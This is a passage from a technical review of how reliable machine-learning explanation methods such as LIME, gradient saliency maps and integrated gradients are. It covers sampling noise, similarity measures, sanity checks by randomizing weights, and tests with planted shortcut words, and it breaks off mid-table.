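Random sampling is the obvious suspect. A LIME coefficient is built from averages over the copies, and every random copy adds its own error. Independent errors partly cancel, so the error of their sum grows only with the square root of the number of copies $n$. Dividing by $n$ to get the average leaves a standard error of

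$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ depends on the classifier and the text. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many copies. Suppose two words would have coefficients of 0.10 and 0.09 with unlimited copies, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 0.01 at 5,000 copies:

| Copies | Standard error | Chance of ranking the two words in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
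| 1,000 | 0.022 | 38% |
| 5,000 | 0.010 | 24% |
| 20,000 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 80,000 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |

A long review has many words with similar small coefficients, so more pairs of words can easily swap places in the ranking. This could explain the low similarity for film reviews, although the study didn't test it.

Showing only a few features makes the problem more visible, because a tiny difference can decide which features are included. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one record from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 copies per run and five features per explanation. LIME selected only three features consistently, and even their order changed between runs.

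LIME's explanations of images may also vary with the random seed, even when it uses many copies. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) ran LIME on a photograph with two random seeds and 16,384 copies each. The Jaccard index of the two explanations, which is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in at least one, was below 0.4. Two lists of five patches with that score would share at most two.

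Tan and colleagues attribute the noise in image explanations to the weights. In their formula, the weight of a copy falls by a factor of $e^{16}$, or about nine million, for each patch removed. For a picture with 20 patches, a copy that has lost half of them gets a weight of about $10^{-70}$, and only about one copy in 50,000 has lost fewer than two. With such small weights, the ridge penalty dominates the regression and pushes the coefficients toward zero, and what remains depends on a handful of copies. Small weights can't explain the noise in text explanations, because the LIME package gives a text that has lost half its words a weight of 0.50.

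### How the similarity measure changes the result

All of these percentages depend on how the researchers compared two explanations. Take two long lists of words that are identical except that the top two words have swapped places. Their Jaccard index is 1, because it ignores order. Another common measure, rank-biased overlap, compares the top word, then the top two words, then the top three, and so on:

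$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d \ge 1} p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|A_d \cap B_d|}{d}$$

Here $A_d$ and $B_d$ are the top $d$ words of the two lists, and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the researcher chooses. The swap affects only the first term, and the similarity is exactly $p$. The same swap therefore gives a similarity of 50% with $p = 0.5$ and 90% with $p = 0.9$.

In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) show that how stable LIME's explanations appear depends on the similarity measure used. They changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn and compared LIME's explanations before and after. The similarity was 0.90 on a weighted Jaccard index and 0.10 on their version of Kendall's tau, with seven other measures in between.

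They then used DistilBERT and descriptions of symptoms to search for small wording changes that would push the similarity below 50%. The search succeeded for every text when they measured similarity with Kendall's tau, for 24% of texts with rank-biased overlap at $p = 0.5$, and for 2% with the weighted Jaccard index. Their version of Kendall's tau counts every position where the lists differ, so a single new word at the top can push all the others down one place and reduce the similarity to zero. LIME's ordinary variation between runs can also look like a successful attack under a sensitive measure. Burger, Walter and Le (2024) had already warned of this problem with the plain Jaccard index in *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*.

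A stability percentage means little without the name of the measure and the score that measure gives for two runs on an unchanged text. Long texts remain the least studied. The 2025 experiments left out film reviews because the search would have taken about 125 days on one graphics processor.

### Settings that more copies can't fix

LIME's explanation also depends on settings such as the kernel width. Changing them can reverse the sign of a word's coefficient, no matter how many altered copies of the text LIME draws.

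*Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes random sampling from this kind of sensitivity. The researchers generated artificial data with eight numerical features. A decision tree used the first three features to divide the data into six regions, and within each region a different set of three features determined the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

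In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that divided the data, even where other features determined the label. For one of these points, they reduced the spread of LIME's samples to a tenth of the default, and it then found the three correct features. The default samples had probably reached into other regions, so drawing more of them wouldn't have helped. (For numerical data, LIME adds random noise to the values, so the experiment doesn't correspond exactly to deleting words.)

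Zhang and colleagues also list a third kind of uncertainty, in how credible the classifier looks from one text to the next. They trained a simple classifier to separate newsgroup posts about electronics from posts about cryptography, and it reached 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME selected the same three relevant words, including "crypto", in all 100 runs. For another, it selected uninformative words. This variation may come from the classifier rather than LIME, but a user's opinion of the classifier could still depend on which post they saw.

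### Remedies for LIME

The simplest remedy is to draw more copies, which reduces the random error but makes every explanation slower. It also isn't obvious how many are enough. S-LIME, the method that Zhou and colleagues propose, decides this automatically. It uses the Lasso to add features one at a time, and before each addition it tests whether the leading candidate would still beat the runner-up on a fresh set of copies. If the result is too uncertain, it estimates the number of copies it needs and starts again:

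$$n' = n\left(\frac{z_\alpha}{z}\right)^2$$

Here $z$ is the size of the lead divided by its standard error, allowing for the noise in both sets of copies, and $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If the lead after 5,000 copies is 0.8 standard errors, S-LIME requires about 21,000 copies; if it is 0.1, S-LIME requires 1.35 million. No number of copies would settle the order of two equally important features, so S-LIME limits the number of copies and finishes without testing when it reaches that limit. Telling the user that the features are tied would arguably be more useful. The test also does not check whether a linear model describes the classifier well.

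*BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses Bayesian regression to combine data from the altered copies with prior knowledge, which may come from another explanation method. In the simplest form of such a regression, each coefficient is a weighted average of the prior value and the value from the data. Suppose the correct coefficient is 0.10, two runs of LIME give 0.08 and 0.12, and the prior is 0.30. With equal weights, the results become 0.19 and 0.21. The gap between the runs halves, but both results are much further from 0.10. Zhao and colleagues report that prior knowledge improved consistency, robustness to kernel settings and fidelity, but these benefits depend on having a good prior.

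GLIME removes the weights and instead draws more copies from the region where the weights would have been high. Tan and colleagues prove that this version has the same limit as LIME and reaches it exponentially faster. But at a kernel width of 0.25, their formula removes each patch in only about one of every nine million copies. For a picture with 20 patches, a set of 1,000 copies would almost certainly contain only unaltered pictures. The regression would then have no data for distinguishing the patches, so the explanation would be stable but useless. A wider kernel avoids this, and GLIME also lets the user choose a different way to draw copies, such as adding Gaussian noise. The user then has to justify that choice, just as they would have to justify a kernel width.

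Another approach is to eliminate the random draws. According to Tan and colleagues, a variant called DLIME fits its linear model to training examples with the same label as the input's nearest neighbour. DLIME gives the same result every time, but the user needs the training data, and those examples may be quite different from the input. Fixing LIME's random seed also gives the same result every time, but this only hides the sampling error from the user.

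### Small changes to the input

A small change to the input can alter an explanation even if the prediction stays the same. In the 2023 study, Burger and colleagues replaced up to a tenth of the words in each text, with a minimum allowance of three words, and left the most important words alone. For film reviews, the share of the top five words that stayed in the top five was:

| Change to the review | Words that stayed in the top five |
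|---|---|
| None, LIME simply run again | 82–83% |
| Random replacements | 78–84% |
| Replacements selected to change the explanation | 72–75% |

Random rewording added little to the ordinary variation between runs. Even with the selected replacements, that variation could account for most of the loss of overlap for the reviews. The changes mattered more for the texts about gender bias, where the overlap for the top two words fell from 87–93% to 71–78%. But replacing three words in an 11-word text is not a small change, since it alters more than a quarter of the words.

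For images, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested a change that does not affect the network's calculations. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. A second network received the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and an adjustment to its first layer cancelled the subtraction. Both networks had 98.3% accuracy and gave identical outputs for corresponding pictures.

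Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, but gradient times input did not. In the two-pixel network, for example, the products are 0.8 and −0.6 before the shift. After it, the pixels are −0.2 and −0.8 and the derivatives are still 1 and −3, so the products become −0.2 and 2.4. These match the integrated gradients for a white baseline, because zero now represents white.

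The integrated gradients maps changed when the baseline was zero in both encodings, but not when it was black in both. Kindermans and colleagues then shifted the pixels by a pattern instead of a constant, which changed the maps for the black baseline too. In one case, the map for a digit showed a hand-drawn cat.

The cat experiment is weaker evidence against integrated gradients than it seems. If the user applied the same shift to the baseline as to the picture, the difference between them would not change, and neither would the map. The experiment mainly shows that the meaning of a baseline depends on how the software encodes the picture. This is still a practical risk, since a user may not know what preprocessing the software applied.

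In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) changed the pictures themselves, using 512 photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. This was true of plain gradients, integrated gradients and a related method called DeepLIFT. Changes selected to disrupt the map had a much larger effect, although the label stayed the same and the network's confidence hardly changed. In one example, the highlighted area moved from a trailer truck to a cloud above it.

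The overlap figure overstates the change a viewer would notice. If the brightest pixels in a map all move one place to the left, the map looks the same, but the overlap may be close to zero. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random changes didn't alter the overall shape of the maps much. The truck example is more serious, because the map highlighted a different object.

They also argue that the maps in these experiments were not necessarily wrong, because the network's sensitivity may really be different at a nearby picture. The two-pixel network behaves like this when its pixels are almost equal:

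| Pixels | Score | Derivative for $x_1$ | Derivative for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | −0.96 | 1 | −3 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | −0.94 | −4 | 2 |

One hidden unit turns off and another turns on between these pictures. The score changes by only 0.02, but both derivatives change sign. Brightening $x_1$ raises the score in one picture and lowers it in the other, so both maps are correct.

### Smoothing the map or training a smoother network

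SmoothGrad reduces such jumps by averaging the maps of noisy copies of the picture. For the two pictures in the table, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives average derivatives of about −1.2 and −0.8 for one and −1.8 and −0.2 for the other. The maps are now similar, but neither describes the slope at its own picture, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the attributions slightly less precisely local. SmoothGrad also inherits the weaknesses of the method it averages. Kindermans and colleagues found that smoothed gradient times input still changed when they shifted the pixels. Because the noise is random, SmoothGrad also brings back variation between runs, which falls with the square root of the number of copies.

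Developers can instead train the network to have steadier gradients. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, explain the idea with a single-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$. Its gradient is $H'(w \cdot x)\,w$, so the gradients at two nearby inputs differ by at most

$$\big\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\big\| \le \max|H''| \cdot \|w\|^2 \cdot \|x' - x\|$$

The less the function curves, the less the map can change. This limit doesn't apply to a ReLU, whose slope jumps from 0 to 1, so it is a reason to try the method but not proof that it works on ordinary ReLU networks.

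Bhusal and colleagues compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which trains the network on pictures altered to make it fail. A third version of each network also blurred its own feature maps after an early layer. They tested the maps on 1,000 pictures from each of three datasets. The stability score in the table compares the change in a plain gradient map with the change in the network's logits, and lower is better:

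| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| Accuracy, ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Stability score, Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Stability score, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Stability score, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

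When the researchers added noise to the pictures, adversarial training made the maps more stable, and blurring made them more stable still. But adversarial training worsened the score in the table, and blurring only partly reversed this. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the score is relative to the change in the logits, and adversarial training is meant to make the logits change less. The score can therefore worsen even if the maps don't become more erratic.

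Losing 10 to 30 percentage points of accuracy is a lot to give up for a steadier map. The method also produces a new network, so it can't explain one that is already in use. In a study by Bhusal and colleagues, 65 graduate students rated their trust in the classifications at 2.02 out of 5 when they saw maps from the ordinary networks and 3.14 when they saw maps from the blurred ones. The blurred networks were about ten points less accurate on both datasets that the students saw, so a cleaner map can increase trust in a worse classifier.

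These results come from convolutional networks and fairly small images, and Bhusal and colleagues leave transformers for future work. The text experiments are similarly limited, since the 2025 study again used DistilBERT. The comparison of training methods also doesn't show how much a map changes when developers repeat the same training with a new random seed. A later test compares text models that differ only in their random initialization.

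### Stable explanations can be wrong

An explanation method can be stable and still be wrong. A method that always highlighted the first word of a text would be perfectly stable, so Zhou and colleagues seem to go too far in calling stability the most important property of an explanation method. On the artificial data of Zhang and colleagues, repeated runs of LIME in several regions kept selecting the features that divided the data and missing the ones that determined the label. A user who checked only for agreement between runs would have had little reason to doubt the explanations.

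Zhang and colleagues nevertheless rely on stability in their last experiment, in which they trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial system that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. They judged LIME's explanations trustworthy because the selected features, which included race and age, varied little between runs and between two defendants. Their own artificial data show why stability isn't enough to establish that an explanation is correct. Even a correct explanation of the random forest would be only indirect evidence about COMPAS, whose model they couldn't access.

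Instability is easier to interpret if the user changes one thing at a time. If LIME gives different explanations for the same text, model and settings, the difference must come from its sampling. If a plain gradient map changes after a tiny change to the picture, the network's slope really has changed, and smoothing the map would hide that. The user can confirm the change in slope by brightening the same pixel slightly in both pictures and comparing how much the score changes.

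## Whether a map depends on what the model learned

A saliency map can also be stable because it depends on the picture and hardly at all on the classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests for this. Each test destroys what a network has learned and compares the maps before and after. If a method's maps stay the same, they can't help anyone debug the network, because they don't depend on what it learned.

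### Replacing the weights

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the layer that outputs the logits and working back towards the input until all the weights are random. A variant randomizes one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues applied the test to Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that they randomized in 17 steps, and to small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

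They compared the maps using four measures:

- the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how two maps order the pixels, with the signs of the attributions kept
- the same correlation after taking absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern patch by patch
- the correlation between histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record the direction of edges in each part of a map

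| Method | Effect of randomizing the weights |
|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Grad-CAM | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changed, however many layers were random |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | The object's outline stayed visible, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once |

In one example, the researchers applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's bone age. The maps from a trained network and a network with completely random weights were virtually indistinguishable.

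The result for Grad-CAM is less clear than it looks in the table. On Inception v3, its SSIM stayed about as high as that of guided backpropagation, but the researchers counted Grad-CAM as passing and guided backpropagation as failing.

### Shuffling the labels

In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained one network on the correct labels and another on the same pictures with the labels randomly shuffled. A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorizing individual pictures. Their small networks trained on shuffled labels reached more than 95% accuracy on the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers then compared the two networks' maps for the same test pictures.

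The maps from plain gradients and SmoothGrad changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided backpropagation map did change visibly in this test, but the map for the model trained on shuffled labels still gave most of the digit positive relevance. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input changed mainly in sign, and the digit remained easy to recognize. An analyst who saw only one of these maps could easily mistake it for the explanation of a working classifier.

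### Why edges and outlines survive

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no training or classifier, so its output can't explain a prediction. But Adebayo and colleagues found that this output looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. A viewer who expects a network to recognize a bird by its outline might accept either picture as an explanation.

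Even an untrained network can produce such a picture. Take a long strip of pixels with values of 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right, and a network that adds up the outputs of

$$h_i = \text{ReLU}(2x_i - x_{i+1})$$

Every unit is on except the one at the last dark pixel, where 0.4 − 0.9 is negative. Each pixel's derivative is 2 − 1 = 1 away from the edge, −1 at the last dark pixel, and 2 at the first bright pixel. The map is therefore uniform except at the edge, even though the filter is untrained. Adebayo and colleagues give the same argument for a single 3 by 3 filter and suggest something similar may happen in deeper networks.

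Methods that multiply by the input have a further reason to preserve outlines. In this example, two networks have unrelated random gradients for the same four pixels:

| Pixel value | Gradient, network A | Gradient, network B | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.8 | −0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.40 | −0.48 |
| 1.0 | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.80 | −0.70 |

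The absolute values of both products increase from the darkest pixel to the brightest, so their rank correlation is 1, but it falls to 0.2 when the signs are kept. Bright pixels dominate both maps because the picture is the same, and the difference between the networks appears only in the signs.

### Objections to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, argued that the method seemed to fail because of how Adebayo's team processed its maps. Their reply, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), responds to a workshop paper the team published earlier that year and covers only integrated gradients on MNIST.

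Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST picture are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives all of them an attribution of zero, whatever the network. If a fraction $k$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining absolute values are unrelated, the expected rank correlation is about

$$\frac{3k}{3k + (1-k)^2}$$

The correlation between the maps of two unrelated networks is 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are, so the maps would seem almost identical. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation after randomization fell to about 0.4. Two random vectors multiplied by the same digit had a correlation of 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the digit. With the signs of the values kept, the correlation fell to zero.

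This is a good defence of the numbers that integrated gradients produces, but not of the usual picture, which shows only their absolute values. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative attributions separately, and say that they have not shown the methods to be trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which came out after their reply, gives correlations for both the signed attributions and their absolute values.

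Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. If a random network also responds mainly to the digit, its map will look similar even if the method works correctly. ImageNet photographs may have the same problem, since many show a single centred object.

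They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use a different part of the picture from a random one:

- They deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones.
- They added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy.
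- They put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to label the pair by whichever photograph belonged to the first of two groups of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy.

On these tasks, guided backpropagation and plain gradients both gave different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso and baboon example, the random network's map covered both photographs, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso, which determined the label. Although the evidence consists of example pictures, it refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. Since both methods passed, the test may be too weak to choose between methods.

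Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, give two reasons not to rank methods by how much their maps change. The first is that noise gets an excellent score. For each pair of corresponding patches in two maps, SSIM multiplies a factor that compares their average values by this one:

$$\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A, B) + c}{\text{Var}(A) + \text{Var}(B) + c}$$

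Here $A$ and $B$ are the two patches and $c$ is a constant. If a method outputs random speckle, the covariance is about zero and so is this factor, unless the variances are tiny. In deep networks, plain gradients look a lot like noise, so they may pass the test partly because they are noisy.

The second reason is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour unchanged. If a patch of grass has no effect on the lower layers' output, it can't affect the network's output whatever the top layers' weights are, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark both before and after randomization. Strongly active units also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. A theorem by Binder and colleagues implies that when the more active group raises that unit's input,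 the chance that the weaker group raises it more is only about 3%.

Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When the researchers randomized one late layer of one such network, ResNet-34, its logits still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a map that changed completely would have been wrong. They also blurred the regions that each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction dropped. Guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients on this test. They conclude that randomization should be a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map at all.

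These objections don't explain why guided backpropagation gave almost the same map of a bone X-ray when every layer was random, since no trained lower layers remained to preserve anything. The result fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when the network's weights are random. So a sharp guided backpropagation map of an ordinary picture is not evidence that the network has learned anything. The case against integrated gradients is much weaker, since it mostly concerns maps that omit the signs of the attributions.

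### Text classifiers

Text has no outlines to preserve, so the image results may not carry over. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) randomized the weights of Inception and a BERT sentiment classifier layer by layer. They computed integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the distance from the baseline.

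For images, the version with the multiplication kept the outline and had about twice the SSIM of the version without it. For text, the median cosine similarity between the original and randomized explanations was close to zero for both versions. BERT represents each word or piece of a word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Integrated gradients assigns an attribution to every number in the list, and the researchers added these up to get one value per word. According to them, the similarity was low because embeddings have no strong visible structure and positive and negative attributions cancel in the sum.

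The contrast between images and text may be partly due to the measures. Cosine similarity takes account of signs, and when Kokhlikyan and colleagues used the Spearman correlation for images, it was also near zero after they randomized only the last layer. Their averages come from just ten examples. The finding that integrated gradients for text depends on the weights looks sound, but it is less certain that text explanations are more sensitive to them than image explanations are.

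*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) reports a different problem: retraining a model can change its explanations. The researchers trained pairs of classifiers that differed only in the random starting weights of their final layers. They used four pretrained language models (BERT, RoBERTa and smaller versions of each) and four datasets (financial headlines, film review sentences, full film reviews and biographies). The classifiers in each pair agreed on 88% to 98% of labels.

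The researchers then took texts that both classifiers labelled alike and compared the top 25% of words in the two explanations. They also compared each trained classifier with a copy whose final layers were random. The table shows the average Jaccard index, on a scale from 0 to 100, where two lists of ten words with eight in common would score 67:

| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained classifier and copy with random final layers |
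|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| SHAP | 65 | 29 |

In one example, both classifiers rated a sentence about a "deftly wrought suspense yarn" as positive, but the plain gradient's top six word pieces for each had only "at" and "yarn" in common. One list also included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the other included "heart" and "suspense".

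The explanations could still be correct, because two classifiers that give the same label can respond differently when a word changes, and a faithful method should then explain them differently. But the differences are a practical problem for anyone who treats an explanation as a fact about the text or the task, because a new random seed could replace several of the top words.

The high overlap with the randomized copies is also weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because most of the model was the same. The copies kept the trained classifier's whole encoder, the large pretrained part of the network that processes the words. For the gradient methods, the researchers reduced each word's attributions to the length of a vector, which has no sign. SHAP gives each word a single signed value, and this difference may partly explain why its overlap was so much lower.

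The paper also counts it as a failure that explanations of the randomized copies beat random word lists at finding words whose removal flips the label. For BERT on film review sentences, removing words in SHAP's order flipped the label after 26% of the words on average, compared with 49% in random order. Counting this as a failure seems mistaken, because a classifier with random final layers still computes something, and a faithful method should find the words that drive its output. The result does show that a good score on this deletion test is no evidence that the model has learned anything useful.

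Neither text study tested LIME. LIME gets only scores from the classifier, so it cannot directly copy the input's structure the way guided backpropagation does.

### Repeats on newer networks

Most of the recent repeats on vision transformers test a new method proposed in the same paper:

- Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, randomized a modified transformer that produces its own maps. The correlations with the original maps fell below 0.5.
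- *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that randomizing the attention layers of DeiT-small destroyed its maps.
- *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) reports visible changes in Grad-ECLIP maps of ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer.

These results are encouraging, but the last two are based on example pictures, and none of the three fully repeats the 2018 comparison.

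*qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares several methods on a small transformer for medical images. Integrated gradients changed most, with a cosine similarity of 0.628 between its maps before and after full randomization. In the network's built-in map, only 10.9% of the top patches stayed the same, close to the 10% expected by chance, so the ranking had changed completely. The map still scored 0.963, but this doesn't show that it failed the test, because cosine similarity is misleading for maps without negative values. Even two unrelated maps with values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would score about 0.75.

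Other measures can mislead too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because it can stay deceptively high after randomization. When *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of the convolutional network VGG16, only SSIM showed a change in the maps of a new method called SplitLRP. It fell to about 0.5, while the Spearman and HOG scores stayed at about 1.

The choice of network can affect how much a map depends on the learned weights more than the choice of method does. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested guided backpropagation and integrated gradients on three networks that locate objects in photographs. Guided backpropagation was much more sensitive to the weights of EfficientDet-D0 than to those of Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation's special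 rule for them never applies and the method returns a plain gradient. The same would happen in a vision transformer without ReLUs if the software changed only the backward pass through ReLUs.

### What a pass is worth

A method has to pass these tests if its user wants to debug a model or find out whether it learned a shortcut, but not if the user only wants to outline the object in a photograph. Sarpong and Commey go further, calling both tests necessary for any attribution method presented as an explanation of a model, but they agree that passing isn't sufficient.

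A method can easily pass both tests without explaining anything. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random number generator and display the output as a map. Any change to the weights would produce an unrelated map, so the program would get nearly perfect scores. To find out whether a map highlights the right pixels, researchers need a model whose correct explanation they already know.

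## Experiments where the right answer is known

Researchers can know which features a model uses if they train one that is simple enough to read, or if they plant a feature in the training data that an accurate model has to use. They then check whether the explanation method ranks those features at the top. *AttributionLab* (2023) points out that checking whether a map highlights the object is no substitute, because the network may be using something else.

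### LIME on models small enough to read

Ribeiro and colleagues trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees on reviews of books and DVDs. Each model used at most ten words for any review, and the researchers could read off which ones. LIME's explanations, also limited to ten words, recovered more than 90% of them on average for both kinds of model and both sets of reviews. A simpler procedure, which removes the most influential words one at a time, did much worse on decision trees because changing a single word often has no effect on a tree's output.

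The 90% figure measures recall, so it doesn't count words that an explanation includes wrongly. If a tree uses three words of a review, a ten-word explanation that contains those three and seven unused words still has a recall of 100%.

In a second simulation, the researchers labeled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and called a prediction untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. For all four types of classifier tested, a simulated user who discounted those features in LIME's linear model was better at judging whether predictions were trustworthy than one who used any of three alternative explanations.

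Ribeiro and colleagues' test of submodular pick, which used pairs of random forests, also had a known answer. In the training and validation data, each of the ten artificial words appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other. If the classes are equally large, guessing the second class whenever the word appears is right two thirds of the time. In the test data, each word appeared in 10% of each class. LIME led the simulated user to the better forest more often than the one-word-at-a-time procedure did, regardless of how the researchers picked the reviews.

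These results show that LIME works under favourable conditions. Logistic regression is, apart from its last step, a linear model like LIME's surrogate, so LIME was almost guaranteed to succeed on it. The readable models also used only the presence or absence of words, so a review with half its words deleted was an ordinary input. A deep network may use word order, base its decision on many words and respond strangely to fragments. Researchers can't read the correct answer directly from such a network, so they have to design experiments in which they know it in advance.

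### Shortcut words planted in training texts

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) used four methods to explain one prediction of a BERT sentiment classifier. The plain gradient gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, LIME and gradient times input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients gave it a middling one. Without a known right answer, a developer who suspected the classifier of relying on names couldn't tell which method to believe.

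They therefore planted artificial words in three datasets: short film review sentences, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. The new examples made each dataset 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word, "#0" or "#1", gives the label.
- The same word gives the label only if another special word is also in the text.
- Both "#0" and "#1" appear, and their order gives the label.

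The two-word shortcuts imitate a real one that other researchers had found in BERT classifiers of film reviews. If a review contains a rating such as "3 out of 10", these classifiers largely ignore the rest of the text.

Models trained on the altered data labelled at least 99.7% of new shortcut examples correctly, while models trained on the original data got 50%. The planted words must therefore have decided the label. (For a word that counts only in context, this check is weaker than it looks. Every test example contained the context word, so a model that ignored it would also have scored 100%.)

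The table shows precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranked at the top. Only the top-ranked word counts for single-word shortcuts, and the top two count for the others. Each range covers the three datasets. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (length) | 99% | 87–100% | 37–100% | 50–56% |
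| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 31–58% | 100% | 35–92% |
| Integrated gradients | 69–99% | 47–71% | 99–100% | 67–95% |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 98–100% | 59–88% | 100% | 66–85% |

(Integrated gradients explains the logit here, with a mask token as the baseline for BERT and zero for the LSTM.)

The best method for BERT was one of the worst for the LSTM. LIME was the most consistent because it found nearly all the one-word shortcuts in both models. When the shortcut was a pair of words, though, LIME often missed one of them, and a user who sees "3" highlighted without "out of 10" may not recognize the rule.

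The settings mattered as much as the choice of method. One is how the software turns the gradient for a word's embedding into a single score. If the gradient is (0.6, −0.6), its length is 0.85, but its mean is 0 because the two parts cancel. For BERT, using the mean instead of the length lowered the precision to between 34% and 46%. In the toxicity data, the planted word ranked first on average using the length, but with the mean of the logit's gradient, a user would have had to read 48 words down the ranking to find it.

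Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used the mean, found single-word shortcuts only 12% to 13% of the time. A reader of that study could easily have blamed the low rate on gradients in general rather than on the use of the mean.

Integrated gradients was just as sensitive to its baseline. For single-word shortcuts in BERT, a zero baseline gave 29% precision on short sentences and 59% on full reviews. A padding-token baseline gave 79% on short sentences and 28% on full reviews, so neither choice was reliably better. With the mask baseline, switching from the logit to the probability also reduced precision on toxic comments from 69% to about 27%.

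For LIME, raising the number of copies from 100 to 1,000 helped a lot on long texts, and raising it to 3,000 added little. Replacing removed words with BERT's token for unknown words usually worked better than using its mask token. Deleting words, the LIME package's default, was worse on average than replacing them, which is evidence against using that default for neural classifiers.

Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient to find simple word shortcuts in BERT. But the length is never negative, so it can't show which label a word supports. Each figure comes from a single training run, and all the tasks were in English with two labels, so the recommendation may not extend to newer or larger models.

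### Which bugs show up in a map

For images, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted four kinds of bug and tested 15 attribution methods, including LIME:

| Bug | How the researchers created it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading background | Put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest | The maps emphasized the background |
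| Wrong training labels | Flipped 10% of the labels | Maps of a mislabelled picture looked much the same as when the network had trained on its correct label |
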